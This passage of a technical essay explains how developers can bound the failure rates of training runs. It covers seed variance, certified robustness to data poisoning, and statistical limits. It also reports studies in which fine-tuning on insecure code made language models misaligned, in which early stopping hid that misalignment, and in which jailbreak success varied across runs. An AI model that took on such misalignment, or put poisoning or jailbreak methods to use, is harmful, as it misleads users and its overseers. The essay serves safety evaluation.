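However, a version without a significant gap is not necessarily safe, since the Llama model that scored 0.99 points below its copy would also pass by that standard. The right stopping point also depended on the seed. Qwen3-235B passed as late as step 24 with one seed but only up to step 12 with the other, so a developer who chose the stopping point from the first run could have released a misaligned model from the second.

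OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to versions of GPT-4o saved during training, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. The gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They tried only this one reduced rate, so the result does not show how misalignment varies across learning rates.

Changing the data made much more difference than changing the seed. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code made all 12 models misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them without losing more than a tenth of the training progress. This is partly because reckless medical advice is close to what the test measures, as some of its questions concern human safety. Even so, a search limited to insecure code would have missed these failures.

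The results also depended on the choice of score and inputs. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, 13 combinations of model and seed got significantly worse after training on insecure code, compared with seven on the main test. Early stopping had hidden much of Qwen3-235B's misalignment without preventing it. When the researchers gave the early-stopped model three standing instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, it gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 21 to 27% for the copy trained on secure code.

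### The most dangerous version of a released model

For a dangerous ability, the worst case is the highest score, and a search can show only that the maximum is at least as high as the highest score it found. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss language models. A developer cannot take released weights back, and anyone who has them can train the model further, so tests of the model as released do not show what others could turn it into.

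In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity, then tested it on tasks related to misuse. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. These assumptions define the declared set.

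In biology, the further-trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models performed about equally on average. In cybersecurity, the further-trained model scored below o3 and completed none of the simulated attacks on whole networks without hints.

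Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open models errs on the side of caution, because the researchers did not give those models the same further training. The comparison with the High level has no such margin, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the maximum. Their training data were limited and left out some relevant skills, their software tools were simple, and they did not try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study therefore shows what one skilled team achieved in 2025, but a later team with better methods could get more capability from the same weights.

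### How far the result depends on the search

A weak search makes a process look safer than it is. If extra effort stops finding anything worse, that is some evidence that the search is close to the minimum, but it may only have reached the limit of its method. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tried several alternatives to their main training method, and none raised the scores by more than four percentage points. This makes a large missed gain less likely, though one team devised all the attempts.

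A search works best when similar conditions give similar scores. If a high learning rate produces poor models, a developer can try a slightly higher one and follow the trend. This does not work for seeds, because the order of seed numbers has no relation to the scores.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Suppose a developer wants to know how much harm wrong labels could do in a data set of 128 examples, each with one of two labels. Testing every way to get one label wrong takes 128 training runs, and testing every way to get five wrong takes about 265 million.

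The result of a search can also depend on who runs it. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to stop once the results look acceptable, and an outside team may try something that did not occur to the developer. A useful report states which conditions the searchers tried, how much computing they used and which attempts failed, so that readers can judge whether a finding of no serious failure means much. Readers need less of this detail when the search did find a failure, because anyone can retest the failed model.

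### Following every permitted data set through training

A certificate has to cover all 265 million sets of wrong labels without training on each. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this by tracking a range for every weight instead of a single value. The range includes every value that the weight could have reached with any permitted data.

1. Set each weight's range to a single point, its actual starting value.
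2. For each example in the next batch, calculate the lowest and highest outputs that the network could give, over all weights in their ranges and all permitted versions of the example.
3. Work backwards from these outputs to the lowest and highest gradient for each weight.
4. Combine the gradient ranges across the batch. If the declared set allows n examples to change, use the n changes that push the average gradient furthest, separately for each weight and direction.
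5. Move both ends of each weight's range, allowing for the worst gradient in each direction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until training ends, then calculate a lower limit on the score over all weights in the final ranges.

With learning rate α, step 5 is

new lowest weight = old lowest weight − α × highest gradient,

new highest weight = old highest weight − α × lowest gradient.

If the ranges contain every reachable weight before a training step, they also contain every reachable weight after it. The final ranges therefore include every model that the permitted data could produce. They normally also include many models that the data could not produce, so the certified score can be lower than the true minimum but never higher.

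A model with one weight is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it predicts θx, and training starts from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The only training example has x = 1 and a label y that could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The loss is ½(θx − y)², so the gradient at x = 1 is θ − y.

In the first step, θ is 0 and the gradient lies between −1.2 and −0.8. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient puts θ between 0.08 and 0.12.

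In the second step, the lowest possible gradient is 0.08 − 1.2 = −1.12, and the highest is 0.12 − 0.8 = −0.68. The range now runs from 0.08 + 0.068 = 0.148 to 0.12 + 0.112 = 0.232.

After two steps, the weight θ is 0.09 times the first step's label plus 0.1 times the second's. If the label is the same in both steps, θ can only range from 0.152, when both labels are 0.8, to 0.228, when both are 1.2. Letting the label change between the two steps does not widen this range.

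Suppose we test the model on x = 1 with a correct label of 1. The certificate guarantees a loss of at most ½(1 − 0.148)², or 0.363. Training with both labels at 0.8 gives a loss of ½(1 − 0.152)², or 0.360. The worst possible loss therefore lies between 0.360 and 0.363, and a developer could establish this with one training run and one certificate.

### Why the ranges widen

The extra width in the example comes from using two different values of θ in one calculation. The result is 0.148 only if the weight is 0.08 when the program applies the update and 0.12 when it calculates the gradient. No real run can do this, but interval arithmetic does not record that both values belong to the same weight.

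The error compounds with each step. In the example, the range calculated after t steps is 0.4 × (1.1^t − 1) wide, while the true range is 0.4 × (1 − 0.9^t) wide. After 20 steps the widths are 2.29 and 0.35, and after 50 steps they are 46.6 and 0.40. The interval calculation pushes the ends of the range further apart, even though real training pulls different starting points together.

For networks with many weights, the limits are loose for additional reasons. The method picks the n most harmful changes separately for each weight, although a real data set contains only one set of changes. It also allows n changes in every batch, as if someone could choose new examples to corrupt each time. Ranges tend to widen as the calculation passes through more layers, and the usual loss function for choosing among several classes gives particularly loose limits. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful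 certificates often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal.

If the declared set lets someone replace an example with anything, the replacement's gradient could be arbitrarily large, and no finite range would contain the result. The developer then has to cap each example's gradient during training, and the certificate applies only to training with that cap.

### The conditions that stay fixed

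These certificates cover only changes in the data. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the initial weights, the order of the examples and the settings stay the same, so a certificate for one seed gives no guarantee for another, even if the data are the same.

They note that these assumptions can be relaxed, but the calculation then takes more computing time and gives looser bounds. In the one-weight example, suppose training could start from any θ between −1 and 1. After 20 steps, the starting point's contribution to the width of the true range has shrunk from 2 to about 0.24, but in the interval calculation it grows to 13.5.

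Developers can cover different seeds more practically by combining certificates with random sampling. The developer draws 59 seeds at random and computes a certificate for each. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of all seeds will then give a score no lower than the lowest of the 59 certificates, whichever permitted data set someone uses.

### Certified results and model sizes

The calculation takes little compute for what it proves. Sosnin and colleagues report that the interval version typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. The difficulty is getting a limit tight enough to be useful.

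Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the method on three practical tasks in an earlier paper, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to predict household electricity use. The limit on its error remained informative even when every training example could change by a small amount. The limit was looser for wider and deeper networks and tighter for larger batches.

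The second task was to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans. The researchers started with a small trained network and fine-tuned its final part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed a rare abnormality new to the network. They proved that fine-tuning would still improve accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 of the 3,000 rare scans in a batch had wrong labels. A hospital could use a result like this to decide how carefully to check its labels.

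The third task was to fine-tune a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. The network had four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and three layers that combine the results. Only the last three changed during the certified training. The limit on the error loosened as more labels could be corrupted, and how quickly it loosened depended strongly on how far each label could move.

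None of these experiments certified the full training of a large network. In the 2025 paper, the experiment closest to a language model used a small network that learned to classify film reviews from numerical summaries produced by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Developers can search for bad outcomes in systems the size of gpt-oss, but they cannot yet use this method to prove that nothing worse exists.

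### When search and proof agree

For very small models, a developer can find the exact limits. In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 examples and allowed one label to be wrong. They trained the model with each possible wrong label and recorded the lowest and highest value of every weight.

They also replaced interval arithmetic with mixed-integer programming, which describes all of training as one optimisation problem and so keeps track of the connections between steps that intervals lose. For every weight, the certified limits matched the most extreme values found by trying all the wrong labels, so no certificate that bounds each weight separately could be tighter.

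The exact calculation gave ranges for the ten weights with a total width of 15.3, compared with 339.7 for the interval calculation, but it took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds. A faster approximation took under three minutes, but its total width was still 207.7, so most of the improvement in this example required the exact calculation.

Using the weight ranges to certify predictions left a small gap between the certified limit on the score and the true one. One wrong label may push the first weight to its limit while a different one pushes the second, but no single wrong label does both. The certificate still has to allow for both weights reaching their limits at once, so exact limits on every weight do not guarantee an exact limit on the score.

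### Voting over models trained on separate data

A developer who is willing to change the system can get a certificate without analysing training. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

A formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example leaves the others in place and changes only one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote. For this to hold, training on the same examples must always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples before training and fixing a random seed for each part.

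Suppose class A gets 70 of 100 votes and class B gets 20. In the worst case, one change to the data moves a vote from A to B, which reduces A's lead by two. After 25 changes, each class has 45 votes. If A wins ties, the prediction is therefore certain to survive any 25 additions or removals. If B wins ties, it is certain to survive 24. In general, the number of changes that a prediction can survive is

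r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of votes, t is 1 if B wins ties and 0 if A does, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the developer calculates r for each rival and uses the smallest result. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one.

The developer turns this into a lower bound on accuracy by calculating the share of test pictures that the vote is guaranteed to classify correctly despite a given number of changes. The table shows the number of changes at which this share falls to half.

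| Pictures | Models voting | Accuracy with unchanged data | Changes at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | Already below 50% |

With 50 models on CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy cannot fall below 50% after any nine additions to or removals from the 50,000 training pictures. More models allow a larger lead in the vote, but each one learns from less data and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models made accuracy and the certificate worse. Even with 50 models, accuracy was well below that of single classifiers trained on all the data, which averaged about 94% in Jordan's experiments, though with a different network.

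If only the labels can be wrong, each model can still learn general features from all the pictures and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 50 voting models trained this way, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% and the certificate covered 25 wrong labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.0% and the certificate covered 392 wrong labels.

Sosnin and colleagues compared this label-only form of voting with their own method, Abstract Gradient Training, on MNIST. Voting gave the stronger certificate in every case they tested, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training analysed a single model in a few seconds. A developer who cannot store and run thousands of models may have to accept the weaker guarantee.

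The certified accuracy from voting can be much lower than the true minimum because the basic calculation treats each test picture separately, as if someone could corrupt different training data for each one. In reality, the same set of changes applies to every picture. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) makes this criticism for attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy.

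Suppose there are two classes and 50 models, and the correct class gets 26 votes on every test picture and wins ties. Two changes to the data could reverse any one of these predictions, so the certified accuracy for two changes is zero. But two changes affect only two models, and a prediction reverses only if both had voted correctly. If every pair of models votes correctly together on the same share of pictures, that share is about 27%, so accuracy cannot fall below about 73%.

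*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reduces this looseness by finding the single set of corrupted parts that does the most harm across the whole test. *Run-Off Election* (2023) replaces the simple majority vote with a more elaborate one. Its certificate has to account for the changes needed for one class to overtake another and for two classes to overtake a third.

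These certificates are unsuitable for an entirely new data set, however the vote count is refined. With simple voting, k models can never certify more than k/2 changes, while two separately collected sets of 50,000 pictures could differ by 100,000 additions and removals. The certificates can show that a few missing or corrupted records will not ruin a model, but they give no useful limit for retraining on data from next year's patients.

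## When only a few training runs are affordable

Developers usually train a large model once. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on a method for training language models across many machines, uses one seed for each configuration and devotes its computing budget to tuning the settings instead of repeating runs. As a guide to the variation between seeds, it cites another team's runs of a model with 134 million weights, although one of its own models has 551 million.

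Training larger models repeatedly is expensive. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites ten runs of a language model with 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. The 59 runs needed for 95% coverage without further assumptions would take about 885,000 GPU-hours, and the largest current models cost far more to train.

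### What one run supports

Suppose a developer does only one training run, and it succeeds. A process that fails 95% of the time would still succeed on its first run one time in twenty, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability that a run fails is 95%.

A Bayesian calculation gives a lower figure by adding a prior. Under a uniform prior, all failure rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely before the run, so the density of f is 1 everywhere. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the observed success, 1 − f, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The new density is

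2(1 − f).

The probability that f is at most u is then 1 − (1 − u)². Setting this to 0.95 gives u = 1 − √0.05, or about 78%.

After n successes and no failures, the density is (n + 1)(1 − f)^n and the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

For ten runs this is 24%, compared with 26% without a prior. The formula with the uniform prior is the same except that it has n + 1 in place of n, so the prior has the same effect as one extra successful run. That matters a lot when there is one real run and very little when there are ten.

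A stronger prior can outweigh the data. The last column of the table uses a prior worth 20 earlier runs with one failure.

| Successful runs, no failures | Limit without a prior | Limit with a uniform prior | Limit with a prior worth 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 95% | 78% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 24% | 9.8% |

With the stronger prior, the first real run lowers the limit by less than one percentage point.

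The uniform prior is not neutral. Before any runs are observed, it gives a 50% chance that more than half of all runs fail, which few developers would believe about a process they had already refined. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compare several priors that statisticians use to express ignorance and find that they give very different results when no failure has occurred. After ten successes, the Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1, gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 17%, and more extreme priors of the same type can give limits arbitrarily close to zero.

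Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real knowledge. In their example, an older contrast agent for medical scans caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent had one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. An analyst who expects the new agent to resemble the old one, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%, gets a limit of 0.11%. Most of the difference comes from the assumption of resemblance, since 0.75% was already well below the limit that data from 167 patients could establish.

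The statistician Wesley Eddings objected that a prior is a dubious way to represent ignorance, and suggested reporting how well each failure rate explains the data. For example, a single success is one twentieth as likely if the failure rate is 95% as it is if the failure rate is zero. Winkler replied, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), that people usually have to make a decision, which requires a probability, and that those with small samples are obliged to think hard about the prior.

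The best source of a prior for a training process is a record of similar processes. Reliability engineers use records of similar equipment in the same way when a piece of equipment has never failed. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, note that such data often give more accurate results than a prior meant to express ignorance. The training record has to include crashed and abandoned runs, and the developer should report how the limit changes under other reasonable priors.

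### Smaller models as substitutes

A developer can often train a small version of a system many times for the price of one large run. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights, the cost of a run grows with the square of that number. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion weights costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million. If all 64 runs of the 134-million-weight model succeeded, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 4.6%. Applying that bound to the large model assumes that the large model fails no more often than the small one.

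The PolyPythia collection is a useful test of this assumption. It has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied both the initial weights and how they shuffled and grouped the data.

Training was largely stable. At each size, accuracy followed a similar course for nearly every seed, although the models often disagreed on individual questions. Only two runs, both with 410 million weights, had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one of four tasks. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

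The two-standard-deviation rule can miss a cluster of failed runs. In a group of ten, two equally bad runs inflate the standard deviation so much that neither can lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. Here the loss spikes and an analysis of the weights identified the same two runs, so the finding does not depend on this rule alone.

A developer who had trained only the four smaller sizes would have seen forty runs without an outlier and could have concluded that the failure rate was at most about 7%, assuming all four sizes shared the same rate. At the next size, 410 million weights, two of ten runs were outliers. If size had no effect on failure, the chance that both outliers would be among the largest models would be about 4%. This suggests that larger models fail more often, but it is far from certain. The failure rate at 410 million weights is also uncertain, with one-sided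 95% limits of about 4% and 51%.

Other measures of variation shrink as models get larger. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of PolyPythia models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again across seeds, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions differed most on rare words.

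A small model can therefore exaggerate the ordinary spread of a larger one and still miss a failure that occurs only at the larger size. A failure can also occur only at the smaller size. Zhao and colleagues found the failed group at 0.5 billion weights but not at 1.5 billion on the same data. Fitting a trend across sizes does not remove the problem. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves for the best achievable loss to separate batches of 128 small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes. Those curves describe well-tuned models, and a developer would have much less data for fitting a trend in failures.

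### Early warning signs

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for signs of trouble during training. They measured properties of the weights in each saved version of the model, such as overall size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the versions into five states. Stable runs moved through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state early, skipped the usual next one and later fell back to an earlier state. They began to deviate long before their accuracy dropped.

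The time spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy among the ten largest models, but only 3% among the models with 160 million weights, where no run failed. A high figure is easy to reach when two of ten results are extreme, so the method needs testing on new failures. More encouragingly, states learned from three of the four smaller sizes also identified the two bad runs at the largest size.

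The method does not yet help much with stopping a bad run early. Reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which point a developer has used 84% of the compute. The researchers also scaled each measurement by comparing runs of the same size, which a developer with only one run can't do. A developer can watch for loss spikes in a single run, but a model can lack a skill even when its loss is smooth, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

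### Repeating only part of the training

Large language models usually go through pretraining on a great deal of text, which produces a base model, followed by shorter stages of fine-tuning. Repeating only the later stages is much cheaper. Write B for the base model and X for the final score. The variance of X has two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | B)] + Var(E[X | B]).

The first part is the average spread among models fine-tuned from the same base, and the second is the spread among the averages for different bases. Fine-tuning one base several times gives an estimate of the first part but no information about the second.

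Chang and colleagues took 75 base models with a billion weights each, three trained on each of 25 data sets. They made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same safety training but different random seeds. They then sent all 150 models jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get around safety training, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the base model for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%.

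With the data held fixed, repeating only the safety training would capture 19 of the remaining 51 points, or about 37% of the variance, so the estimated standard deviation would be about 61% of the full value. These shares are imprecise, since the 95% interval for the base model's share runs from 16% to 59%.

Repeating only the safety training missed even more of the variation in the set of requests that succeeded. After correction for sampling noise, the results of two models from the same base had a correlation of 0.984 across requests. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models had different bases trained on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. Repeating the safety training ten times on one base would therefore produce ten models with nearly the same weak points.

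Reusing the pretraining seed did not restore the agreement. When the researchers repeated one base model's pretraining with its original seed, the resulting models had a correlation of only 0.844 with one another and with the original's models. Small differences in processor arithmetic were enough to produce a base model with different weaknesses.

Pretraining is not always the largest source of variation in a score. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT models in which changing the fine-tuning seed altered individual predictions more than changing the pretraining seed did. A developer therefore has to find out which stage most affects the score in question.

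Repeating only part of training is most misleading when the failure begins in the base model. Suppose 5% of base models have a defect that no fine-tuning removes, and that nothing else goes wrong. Ten complete runs would all succeed about 60% of the time, but ten fine-tunings of a single base model would all succeed 95% of the time, because they test only one base model. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed of a late training stage from one shared starting point, and rightly warns that the resulting spread does not measure variation in the full process.

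Zhao and colleagues' method of replacing the last layers with random weights and retraining has the same gap. Every run starts with the other layers of the same pretrained model, including any flaws in them. The short retraining was also too limited to fully restore the original model's exam performance, so the share of failed runs is a failure rate for the retraining, not for the process that first produced the model.

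### Repeats of larger models

Some researchers have repeated the later stages of training for much larger models. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights to write programs. They repeated the training with three seeds for each of three reward rules, always starting from the same fine-tuned model. The standard deviation of the success rate was about 0.7 to 1 percentage point for the smaller model and at most about 0.5 for the larger one.

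The rates of individual failure types varied more between seeds than the overall success rate did. Under the strictest reward, the larger model wrote incorrect programs for 49.0% of hard problems, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds. A developer who needs to bound one type of error therefore can't rely on the stability of the overall success rate. Each run of the larger model took about 11,000 hours of processor time, not counting pretraining.

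Stability can also depend on the training method. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares three methods on a model with 0.8 billion weights. On one task, three runs with the new method, ART, scored between 68.4% and 83.2%, while scores for each of the other two methods varied by at most 1.6 points. On a different model, one ART run failed at mathematical word problems.

Complete repeats of pretraining are rarer. According to *Physics of Language Models*, chance alone can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion weights. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the 3-billion-weight model's average score was steady across three seeds, but its accuracy on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. Repeats like these help estimate ordinary spread, but they are nearly useless for ruling out a failure cluster, because three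 successful runs still leave an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate.

### Testing the finished model

A developer can also test the model that the single run produced. Suppose 5% of runs produce bad models, and a test catches 80% of bad models and passes 98% of good ones. Of 1,000 runs, 50 produce bad models, and 10 of these pass. Of the 950 good models, 931 pass. So 10 of the 941 passing models, or about 1.1%, are bad.

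In general, if a share f of models is bad, the test catches a share c of those, and good models pass with probability g, then

P(bad | pass) = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)g].

The result depends heavily on c.

| Share of bad models caught | Bad models that pass, per 1,000 runs | Share of passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 0% | 50 | 5.1% |

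If the test misses this kind of failure completely, a pass provides no reassurance. The share of bad models rises slightly, from 5% before the test to 5.1% among models that pass, because the test rejects some good ones.

An average catch rate can hide such a gap. Suppose 40 of the 50 bad models have a familiar defect that the test catches 95% of the time, and the other 10 have an unfamiliar one that it catches 20% of the time. The test still catches 80% overall, but 8 of the 10 bad models that pass have the unfamiliar defect. If a second test had the same catch rate for each defect, 0.7% of the models that pass both tests would be bad. If the second test also caught 80% overall but its misses were unrelated to the first test's, the share would be 0.2%. Adding a different kind of test is therefore better than adding another of the same kind.

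*Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on bad security advice that the training prompts presented as teaching material. When later requests mentioned a similar teaching context, some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 29.8% of the time. A test has to include that context to reveal the problem, so an ordinary test could miss it.

Tests designed around one model may also work less well on the next. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 ways of disguising a harmful request by how often each succeeded. The top-ranked disguise was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base, but in only 27% of pairs whose bases were trained separately on the same data. They suggest that each new pretraining run may need its own adversarial testing.

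To estimate a test's catch rate, a developer needs to run it on models known to be bad. If the test catches four of five, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is only 34%. If the true rate were 34%, about 3.4% of passing models would be bad. Developers can create more bad models deliberately, for example by training on harmful data, but these may be easier to catch than models that turn out bad by accident.

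Assuming a high false-positive rate to be cautious can make a positive result seem less worrying than it should. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three as a cautious limit on the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child has the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%. Similarly, a model that fails the test in the example above has a 68% chance of being bad. A developer who assumes, to be safe, that 10% of good models fail would calculate that chance as 30% and might dismiss a real warning.

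An imperfect test also weakens the limits on the process's failure rate. The 95% limit after one successful run assumes that the developer can recognise every failure. If the test misses 20% of bad models, a process that always produces bad models would still pass one time in five, so one pass cannot rule out any failure rate at 95% confidence. After ten passes, the limit is about 32% if good models always pass, compared with 26% for a perfect test.

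### Choosing between runs, substitutes and tests

To support a claim about an existing model, the developer should spend the money on better tests of that model. In the example, raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% halves the share of bad models among those that pass, to about 0.5%. More training runs would improve the estimate of f but provide no other information about this model. Training several models and keeping the highest scorer works poorly when the score differences are mostly test noise, because a lead due to chance does not carry over to new questions.

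To support a claim about future training, the developer should first set the highest acceptable failure rate, f, and check whether it can afford about 3/f complete runs. If it can, complete runs are the best choice because they include every stage. If not, the developer should repeat the cheapest version of the process that still contains the likely cause of failure. It can repeat only the fine-tuning if the failure arises there, or train smaller models if the failure arises in pretraining and also occurs at small sizes.

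If a developer can afford five training runs of a large model and all five succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 45%, at 95% confidence. The developer could instead train the large model once and spend the rest of the budget on 400 runs of a model a tenth the size, each at a hundredth of the cost. If all 400 succeed, the limit for the small model is 0.7%, but the PolyPythia results are a reason not to assume that the larger model is as reliable. If some of the 400 fail, the developer learns what to look for and can check whether its tests detect the failed models.

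The second plan is usually better when five complete runs could not support the required claim. The developer should then test every retrained model before release and report the 0.7% as a limit for the small model only.
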